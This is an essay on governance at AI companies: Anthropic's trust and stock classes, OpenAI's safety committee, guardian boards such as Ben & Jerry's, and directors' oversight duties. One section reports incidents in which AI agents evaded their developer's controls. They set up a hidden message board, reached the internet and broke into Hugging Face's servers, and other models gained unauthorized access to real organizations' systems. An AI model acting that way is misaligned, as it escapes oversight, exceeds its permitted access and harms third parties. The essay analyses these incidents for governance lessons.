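In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers described three ways to make a major change to the trust. The trustees could agree on it with the stockholders. They could also agree on it with the company's directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of them. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

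Anthropic called the supermajority route a "failsafe", and its critics have focused on it. According to Longterm Wiki, the later threshold in the pre-listing charter was 85 percent of the voting power, and an alternative route required 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that amending the charter to modify the trust also required at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so the trust's four directors could have blocked the change. The post warned that this protection might not extend to changes in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

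Before the listing, investors could use the failsafe. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could terminate the trust. Investors can no longer reach a majority in any general vote without the founders, let alone a supermajority.

The founders would also need other stockholders' support if the 85 percent threshold still applied after the listing, which isn't certain. With 61 percent of the votes, they would need another 24 percentage points, or about three-fifths of the 39 percent that other stockholders hold.

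Mowshowitz concludes from the new filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That may be correct, but in the prospectus's cover summary Anthropic wrote only that Class E stock votes "on certain limited matters". Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections. That description would fit a rule that the founders need the employees' consent to remove a safeguard, but it does not establish that the two groups' combined votes would be enough to overrule the trust.

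Delaware law also makes a simple override unlikely. A class of stock normally gets its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust is the only holder of Class T stock. Founders and employees would therefore need another mechanism, such as a term in the trust agreement that requires the trustees to comply or hand over their stock. Anthropic has planned for a possible transfer of the stock. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the new holder were not bound by Anthropic's mission. Anthropic said such plans were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

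Morley and colleagues defended the failsafe as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, it now serves a different purpose, because an override by founders and employees would protect the company's managers from the people who oversee them. The employees could still refuse to support an override. By Mowshowitz's account, their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes may care less about the share price than ordinary investors do. But they work for the founders and might side with them, as OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive against the board.

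### The case for the trust and the doubts about it

Anthropic's case for the trust is that public benefit status lets directors protect the general public but gives them little incentive to do so. It said the trust would supply that incentive by acting, in effect, as "a different kind of stockholder". It expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme risks. For example, they could make sure managers had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic dangers instead of trying above all to be first to market.

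Morley and colleagues add that the founders saw few laws or norms limiting AI companies from outside. The founders also believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially, so they wanted a structure that investors would accept. This helps explain why the trust has a great deal of power over directors but almost none over daily business.

The trust's independence has been in doubt from the start, because the company's board chose the first trustees. Its lawyers said openly that they wanted both a degree of independence and a close working relationship. The board's influence should fade as trustees leave, but trustees choose their own successors after consulting the chief executive, so they may well keep choosing people he finds acceptable.

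Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, the founding trustee best known for technical work on AI safety, has left. Bernanke and Fontaine know a lot about running institutions and about national security, but they would probably need advisers to judge whether a model was safe.

AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies, objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic responded to worries about the override by saying that the trust is an experiment, that few people get something like this right on the first try, and that the required supermajority would grow as the stakes rose. That is a good argument for allowing amendments, but it doesn't explain why the public couldn't read the terms.

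Public stockholders also have a grievance, but their grounds for complaint are limited because they knew the terms and still paid about a third more than the offer price when trading opened. Anthropic had warned them that they could not change the outcome of a general vote, and that the interests of the trust and the founders might differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The company defended the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and declined to comment when Reuters asked about the structure.

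People who own no stock have no obvious way to enforce the trust. Its purpose includes their interests, but Morley and colleagues mention only the company and certain stockholders as able to enforce it. The trustees choose most of the company's board, so the company is unlikely to sue them for being too passive. Those stockholders could sue, but they would have little reason to if the trustees' passivity made them money. By contrast, two state attorneys general can take the directors of OpenAI's foundation to court on the public's behalf.

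## Whether directors appointed to guard a mission do so

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation directors are supposed to act for people who cannot elect, pay or dismiss them. They gain little personally by resisting investors and lose little if resisting proves a mistake. Scholars have drawn opposite predictions from this. One is that these trustees and directors will do too little to protect the mission, because nearly everyone they deal with wants the company to grow. The other is that they will do too much, because they can spend other people's money on their own idea of the mission.

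### Doing too little

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales named the first prediction "amoral drift" when explaining why listed companies with social aims tend to lose them. A bidder might offer stockholders a good price for a clean company, planning to raise profits by polluting. Most stockholders may dislike pollution, but each sells because each owns too few shares to affect the outcome. Directors who want to keep control expect such a bid and choose the dirtier strategy themselves. Hart and Zingales's remedies shift power from ordinary stockholders to the board or a controlling owner, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

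According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, both companies guarded against stockholders when the greater threat came from staff and computing suppliers. Young AI companies pay their staff, and sometimes these suppliers, partly in stock because they can't afford to pay enough in cash. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as an investor does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. On this account, the directors who dismissed Sam Altman had no stockholders to fear but lost to the staff and Microsoft.

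The chapter's account of motives is openly speculative, and OpenAI's staff may have backed Altman out of loyalty as much as for money. It is also unclear how well the theory fits Anthropic, whose founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. The pledge weakens their personal motive for profit, though they may still want to have as much as possible to give away.

Competition can have the same effect on guardians who have no stake. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that if a company with guardians gives up a lucrative but dangerous project, a rival without them will probably take it on. They cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that it would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable one. Guardians who had given in to investors would have accepted that change, but so would guardians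 who thought that pausing alone was pointless, and an outsider can't easily tell the two apart.

### Doing too much at Ben & Jerry's

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, are more interested in the second prediction. They use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the risk that guardians harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

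When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share control with an eleven-member board. Unilever filled two of the seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom the staff ultimately reported.

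For two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disagreements private. In 2008, by the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The directors objected to sales in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. But according to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law barred a company from refusing to sell there while it sold in Israel, so Ben & Jerry's could end those sales only by leaving Israel altogether. Unilever's chief executive for the brand added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly disowned that promise.

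At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and customers, senators and an activist investor complained. Unilever's stock quickly lost almost $10 billion in value. The next year, the company's chief executive announced that he would retire.

The directors were not to blame for all of that. Unilever released disappointing results around the same time, and the news report Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in its shares attributed it to rising commodity prices. New York's state pension fund sold $111 million of stock, less than a thousandth of Unilever's value. Reuters linked the chief executive's departure to the activist's arrival and a failed deal with the drug company GSK. Unilever certainly lost money, time and goodwill because of the dispute, but Fried and Reiter cannot separate its effect on the share price from other causes.

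In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger, whose license the directors had tried to end. The settlement made him the permanent owner of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever, which settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. The two sides soon disagreed about these promises too, and an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected the first groups the board's chair chose.

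Fried and Reiter treat these payments as money the directors extracted by being obstructive. But the payments were also promises of at least $25 million to causes the directors cared about, so the claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their mission is a little too strong.

Fried and Reiter say the boycott was not part of the mission, because the historical mission concerned things like sustainable farming and philanthropy, and the company's articles call it "nonpartisan". But the mission statement they reprint also includes eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities", so a director could conclude in good faith that the boycott was part of the mission. OpenAI's mission, to benefit all of humanity, is even more open to interpretation.

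The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's eventually lost their seats too. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which set a nine-year limit on directors' service. The limit disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. The former directors have challenged the changes in court. Fortune noted that Ben & Jerry's had also accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its activism.

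### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman. In their view, the directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and the researchers they consider most safety-minded, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left. They accept that the directors may have had reasons other than safety, but think the result was counterproductive either way.

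The comparison is weaker on investors' losses. OpenAI's investors had a very bad few days, but the company's valuation was roughly ten times higher by March 2026. The Harvard chapter uses the same five days as evidence that guardians have too little power. Both readings could be right, because a board can be rash in deciding to act and then too weak to carry the decision through, a problem Ben & Jerry's directors also had.

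Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the first two, investors could not remove the guardians, and both boards broke down publicly. Two cases are limited evidence that such boards usually break down. Even if only one in four did, two companies would both have breakdowns one time in sixteen by chance.

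Counting years gives a fuller picture because it includes the years without a breakdown. Ben & Jerry's board had about 21 years before its breakdown, OpenAI's guardians have had nearly eight years in all since the company first took investors' money, and Anthropic's trust has had three. That is two breakdowns in about 32 years combined, or one every 16. If breakdowns happen at a constant rate, the standard 95 percent range runs from about one every four years to one every 130, because there are only two events to estimate from.

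Ordinary directors can evidently cause this kind of trouble too. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk. But in November 2026, six months after they wrote that, Nvidia's board, which does answer to stockholders, accepted Jensen Huang's resignation and then reinstated him eleven days later, after a steep fall in the share price.

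Fried and Reiter don't expect another breakdown at OpenAI soon. They presume that whoever chose the present directors expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would protect the public less than it once might have, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The foundation's directors also have more money to give away when the company does well. These are reasons to expect guardians to do too little, so the two predictions are nearly the same for the next few years. The danger that guardians will do too much grows over the decades, as new people join the board and new controversies arise.

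### The longer record of foundation ownership

Foundations have controlled large companies for generations, especially in northern Europe. Fried and Reiter consider several such companies and set them aside for the reasons in this table.

| Company | Who controls it | Are there outside investors? | Does the controller's purpose conflict with profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that funds research and social causes | Yes | Rarely |
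| Hershey | A trust that pays for a school | Yes | Rarely |
| Bosch | An industrial trust with 93% of the votes | No | There are no outside investors to conflict with |
| OpenAI | A foundation with a mission to benefit humanity | Yes | Often |

The distinction is mostly sound. Hershey's trustees need dividends for the school, so they want much the same thing as other stockholders. But Fried and Reiter seem to rely partly on hindsight when they put Ben & Jerry's among the companies with a sharp conflict. They write that people understood the conflict from the beginning, but also that nobody in 2000 would have imagined the fight over Israel.

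The best-known research on these companies comes from Steen Thomsen's group at Copenhagen Business School. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with others. It found that the foundations were very stable owners, and that their companies borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen said that foundation-owned companies last five times as long as others. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes the research as finding that they are also relatively profitable.

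These findings are observational. Founders tend to hand a company to a foundation when it is already established and would probably have outlived most others anyway. A foundation with a duty to keep its company also won't sell it, which rules out a takeover, a common way for successful companies to end. Fewer dismissals could mean patience or a reluctance to confront managers. Thomsen and colleagues later added that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, had helped pay for the research under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom.

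According to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022), Thomsen and David Schroeder's later study of performance covers companies whose largest owner is a foundation with at least 10 percent of the votes. A foundation with 10 percent usually can't choose a board by itself, so the study provides little evidence about guardians as powerful as OpenAI's.

Novo Nordisk's foundation has about 28 percent of the drug company's shares but about 77 percent of the votes, so it can choose the board, and in 2025 it did. The company had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its stock had fallen sharply. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave because they and the foundation could not agree on how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of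 the company, became the company's chair in November.

So a foundation can act decisively, and nobody reversed this one's decision within days. But it acted because the business was doing badly, which is when other stockholders want action too. The long record of foundation ownership is good evidence that guardians can keep a company alive and profitable. It includes very few cases that test whether guardians will stop a company from doing something profitable and harmful, as the public needs OpenAI's and Anthropic's guardians to do.

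### What seems to make a difference

Much depends on who chooses the directors meant to guard a mission, because without a reward or a penalty, only their own convictions motivate them to do so. Choosing its own members kept Ben & Jerry's board quiet for 18 years and then gave it a chair committed to a cause. At Anthropic, the worry is that the trust will choose directors who suit management too well. According to Fried and Reiter, the four directors holding the trust's seats in April 2026 included Daniela Amodei, a founder. The trust would lose its majority if she sided with the other founders in a dispute.

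Research on foundations suggests that guardians do best when they have some distance from management and a strong sense that the company is theirs to look after, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. It is hard to have both. OpenAI's boards overlap, which removes most of the distance. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so they may never feel like owners. Sørensen knew Novo Nordisk's business because he had run it, but he now chairs both the foundation and the company it is supposed to oversee.

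Directors who guard a mission also need to know what is happening inside the company, including what its staff think. The Harvard chapter suggests that OpenAI's directors in 2023 were too remote from employees to foresee how they would react. Ben & Jerry's directors couldn't control the wording of the boycott announcement, because the people who ran the website reported to the brand's chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed.

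Depending on the company for money can also weaken a mission's guardians. After a dispute over an audit, Unilever stopped paying about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, some of whose trustees also sat on the Ben & Jerry's board. The directors had earlier alleged that Unilever refused to pay them as well. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives its trust a modest sum for expenses, so the trustees depend on the company to hire staff or experts. OpenAI's foundation is much richer, but nearly all of its wealth is OpenAI stock. None of these companies has a guardian with an endowment in unrelated investments, which would avoid both problems.

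Finally, guardians seem to do better when they can act in small steps. Ben & Jerry's directors apparently saved a factory by objecting to its closure, but lost when they tried to end a license. OpenAI's directors went straight to dismissing Altman. A small step does less damage if it fails and gives staff and investors less reason to revolt, so guardians can take it on weaker evidence. Anthropic's trustees are badly placed to take small steps, since their main power is over who sits on the board. OpenAI's safety committee can ask the company to delay a single model, and its chair says it has done so twice.

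## What boards learn about dangerous models and who decides on release

A safety committee can delay a dangerous model only if somebody tells it about the danger in time. Directors don't test models, and most wouldn't know how. They depend on employees to measure what a model can do and on executives to report the results to the board.

### One release at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff test a model before release to estimate how much harm it could do. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers severe harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. It sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model in the second cyber tier could, for example, automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model in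 the third could find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help.

OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a new tier. The scores aren't conclusive, because users with better tools may later get more out of a model than the testers did. The final classification is a "holistic judgment", which lets staff consider evidence that the tests miss but also lets them explain away a bad result. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

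The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. Leadership can approve or reject that advice under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the most serious risks. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the final decision belongs to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designated alternate. The group's members therefore work for Altman, who is also responsible for the company's revenue.

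At OpenAI, the directors on the Safety and Security Committee are the last to review a release. The committee originally made recommendations, but *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. It oversees leadership's decisions and, under OpenAI's commitments to California, can halt a release that leadership has approved.

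If the committee has only a veto, the company can release a model unless the directors learn of a problem and act before the launch. If the company needs the committee's approval first, the model can't be released until the directors are satisfied, even if the committee does nothing. The rule for ordinary releases is presumably in the unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company, so outsiders can't tell which one applies.

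The committee could presumably order OpenAI to withdraw a model after launch, but that would be less useful than stopping it beforehand. Developers struggle to prevent a deployed model from causing harm, and models can spread quickly (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*).

### Who decides at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed to go public, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to KSL. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's prospectus did not make it obvious who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the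 board.

By default, the board could still overrule Dario Amodei on a release or let the committee halt one. But without a written rule, a manager will usually decide whether a model deserves the directors' attention.

Narasimhan should find the basic problem familiar, since drug companies have to show that a product is safe before they can sell it. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, while OpenAI's committee includes two, Kolter and Paul Christiano. A committee of two also can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, so if Narasimhan wanted to delay a model and Liddell didn't, the question would presumably go to the full board.

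The boards of Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta can also overrule their chief executives on a release, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, chooses its board.

### What companies promise in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what twelve companies had promised in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on managing catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

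The table shows the median score in each area and the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, the first row, which is mildly encouraging because a company could improve a great deal by copying its competitors. There is much less to copy on setting limits, where even the best practices combined would earn only 39 percent.

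Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and they leave unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75 percent.

No company scored as high as 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't really solve this problem. It forbids a release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it sets no maximum probability. A director could not use it to determine whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster was acceptable.

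These scores cover written commitments, not conduct. A company can promise an audit and never carry it out, or audit itself thoroughly without mentioning it in its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. Their standard comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and it compares a very young field with industries that have had decades of practice. The overall median score of 18 percent therefore doesn't mean that a company does 18 percent of what it should. The study is better evidence that outsiders can't use these documents to predict what a company will do, or to prove afterwards that it broke its word.

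That weakness matters more now that laws rely on the frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

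OpenAI has assigned responsibility under the EU code to its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland, which provides its models in Europe. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk, the European term for large-scale dangers. That board and the Foundation's safety committee both receive any material changes to the framework. OpenAI has promised to review the framework every year and to write a plan for fixing any breach of the code that it finds.

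This gives European regulators a specific board to question. But the framework doesn't expressly let the Irish directors halt a model, and a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors. The Irish directors would be in a weak position to refuse a model that Altman had already approved.

### The Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the advisory group, Altman and the committee had no release decision to make. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released and only some internal uses. Its loss of control category includes models that evade their developer's controls, as those in the Hugging Face break-in did, but it described most of the tiers in that category as "exploratory".

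OpenAI had warnings before its agents breached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, which it should not have been able to do, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 4 July the agents had overloaded the software service that hosted their messages. Security staff rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The leaders of that response didn't know the message board existed. The agents had a new one by 8 July, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

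The May warning reached neither the leaders who needed it in July nor the directors. A committee that had heard about it in May would have had about six weeks to ask questions. After the tests resumed in July, it would have had only a few days, which is very little time for part-time directors. When events move that fast, a board can help most by making sure beforehand that employees know who must stop a test and who may restart it.

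OpenAI has since begun to write such rules. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff now have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

A director with technical knowledge might also have asked whether OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents' reasoning covered internal cybersecurity tests. The systems covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

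OpenAI's managers couldn't have told the board during the attack that the company's own agents were responsible, because the managers only worked this out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI (2026) said in a public statement dated 21 July that its review had "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", so the committee presumably knew by then.

The committee's next steps are harder to establish. OpenAI's August account of the incident and its lessons doesn't mention the board or the committee. In its longer technical report, OpenAI says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, and that the investigation went through the company's usual safety governance. The report then describes the committee's general role, but that description includes no example of a question the committee asked or a change it required. The directors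 may have questioned management closely or just received updates.

Anthropic's directors had a similar problem, because they could hardly have acted on incidents that management hadn't found. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had the highest-scoring safety framework of the twelve, yet it apparently ran this search only because of an accident at a competitor.

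### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, OpenAI disclosed that after the break-in it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behavior. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 20 September another research model got past OpenAI's network restrictions during training and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November policy statement. That statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also covers the company's decision to hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

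These are good evidence that OpenAI will accept delays when its own tests go badly wrong, but much weaker evidence about its board. In its August account, OpenAI described the first pause as the company's decision and didn't explain whether the directors ordered it, recommended it or heard about it afterwards. It is also unclear who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. If Altman did, the public is relying on him to make the same choice next time. If the committee overruled him, it can stop a release even when the chief executive disagrees. If everyone agreed, the decision doesn't show what would happen in a dispute.

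The November statement describes safety reviews before each stage of a model's life, including research and internal use. This should help with the problem that emerged in July, since reviewing only releases would miss a research model that was never meant to be released. But the statement provides only that the advisory group "may" review decisions, which seems to leave managers some choice about which decisions to send it.

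Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a simple way to judge a company's claim that somebody can stop a dangerous model. The company should name the person who decides, say when the arrangement began, publish a number that outsiders can check, and show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. They consider a power that has never been used or tested to be only "a claim".

OpenAI's committee partly passes. Kolter testified about two delays, which are some evidence that the committee uses its power, but a request that nobody resists doesn't show whether the committee can make an unwilling chief executive wait.

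Counting halted models can also mislead. A committee may halt none because it gets weak safeguards fixed early, or many because its company is reckless. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think the most useful number is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. A company could publish that number without revealing anything about how its models work.

### Getting information from outside management

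Directors who hear only from management can miss a serious problem even if nobody hides it. Suppose a researcher notices something dangerous. She has to report it, and then her team's head, an executive and the chief executive each have to pass it on. If each of the four does so 80 percent of the time, the board hears about

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41 percent

of such problems. Now give the directors a second source that independently finds half of them. They miss a problem only if both routes fail, so they hear about

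1 − (0.59 × 0.5) ≈ 70 percent.

The numbers are invented, and the second source helps less if it relies on the same managers' reports.

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that internal audit should be that second source. An internal audit team works inside the company and checks how well it manages risk, but it is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Schuett uses a standard model that divides staff into three "lines". The first line builds the product and manages its risks. The second supplies expertise and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third, and it tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

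OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to belong in the second line, because it advises the same leaders who run the company. Without having to predict what a new model would do, an internal auditor could have checked whether monitoring covered every risky test and whether the team that noticed the agents' behavior in May had any way to alert the people responsible for security.

Schuett cites research that links internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary companies, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Someone who is good at finding fraud may know very little about AI agents. Schuett accepts that audit slows a company down, that its value depends on the auditors' ability, and that senior managers can gain influence over it. Nvidia's new compliance officer, who will report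 partly to Jensen Huang, faces the same risk of management influence. A board can reduce that risk in internal audit if it, rather than management, hires and dismisses the head of audit.

Boards can also learn about dangerous models from outside investigators. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, investigated the behavior of OpenAI's models in the July incident and published their own report. This gave the directors an account that management hadn't written, though only after the damage had happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators permanent access, which might reveal problems sooner.

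But employees will often know first, as OpenAI's did in May. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists reports from employees, which go to internal teams, as one way to detect an incident. That works if the employee trusts those teams. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger needs to reach the directors without going through those managers, and Schuett suggests internal audit could receive such complaints. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it.

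Events at OpenAI in October 2026 show why that protection matters. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed members of its safety staff who were involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissals, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. This does not prove that OpenAI punished them for raising concerns, but their former colleagues may now be more reluctant to report a problem. The safety committee therefore has a good reason to hear from the three directly instead of relying on the managers who dismissed them.

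## Who can take directors to court

If directors never hear about a dangerous model and the company suffers as a result, a stockholder can sue them for failing to ask. The stockholder sues on the company's behalf, so any money won goes to the company. A person the model injured can sue the company but ordinarily has no claim against directors for supervising the company badly.

### How a derivative suit works

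When directors harm a company by neglecting their duties, the legal claim against them belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors seldom choose to sue themselves. A stockholder can instead bring the claim on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit.

A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf gains only through her shares, which usually means she gains almost nothing. If she has $20,000 of stock in a company worth $1.5 trillion, a recovery of $190 million for the company is worth about $2.50 to her before legal fees. Lawyers who get paid only if they win tend to find, finance and run these cases.

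A stockholder must meet two requirements before her case can proceed. She must have owned stock when the alleged wrongdoing happened, so she can't buy shares after a disaster to sue over it. She must also either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile, generally because at least half of the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially. A director who faces a substantial likelihood of personal liability is considered unable to judge impartially. She has to show all this with specific facts before she can question witnesses or make the company hand over its files, but she can first inspect certain corporate records, including board minutes, under Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law.

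### What an oversight claim must prove

In Delaware, oversight claims are named after Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after the government accused it of rewarding doctors for referrals. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that gave Caremark's stockholders very little, because he thought their case was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches them.

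Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a stockholder can prove such a claim by showing that the directors either completely failed to set up any system for reporting and controlling a risk, or set one up and then consciously ignored it, for example by disregarding clear warnings. Either way, the stockholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. The court classed this as disloyalty, so a charter that exempts directors from paying damages for carelessness doesn't protect them.

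Courts dismissed nearly all of these claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria over the previous two years, but the reports never reached the board. The board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule that managers had to report such results. The directors pointed out that the company had dealt with food regulators. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that nominal compliance with regulations didn't mean the board itself was monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The court said directors have great discretion over how to monitor a risk, but they "must make a good faith effort — i.e., try"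 (quoted in Skadden, 2019).

Boeing's stockholders used the same argument after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the board didn't regularly discuss it. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the case proceed on both theories, because the directors had no real safety reporting system before the first crash and had then treated that crash mainly as a public relations problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) recommended that directors document their oversight in records they could later give to stockholders who used Section 220.

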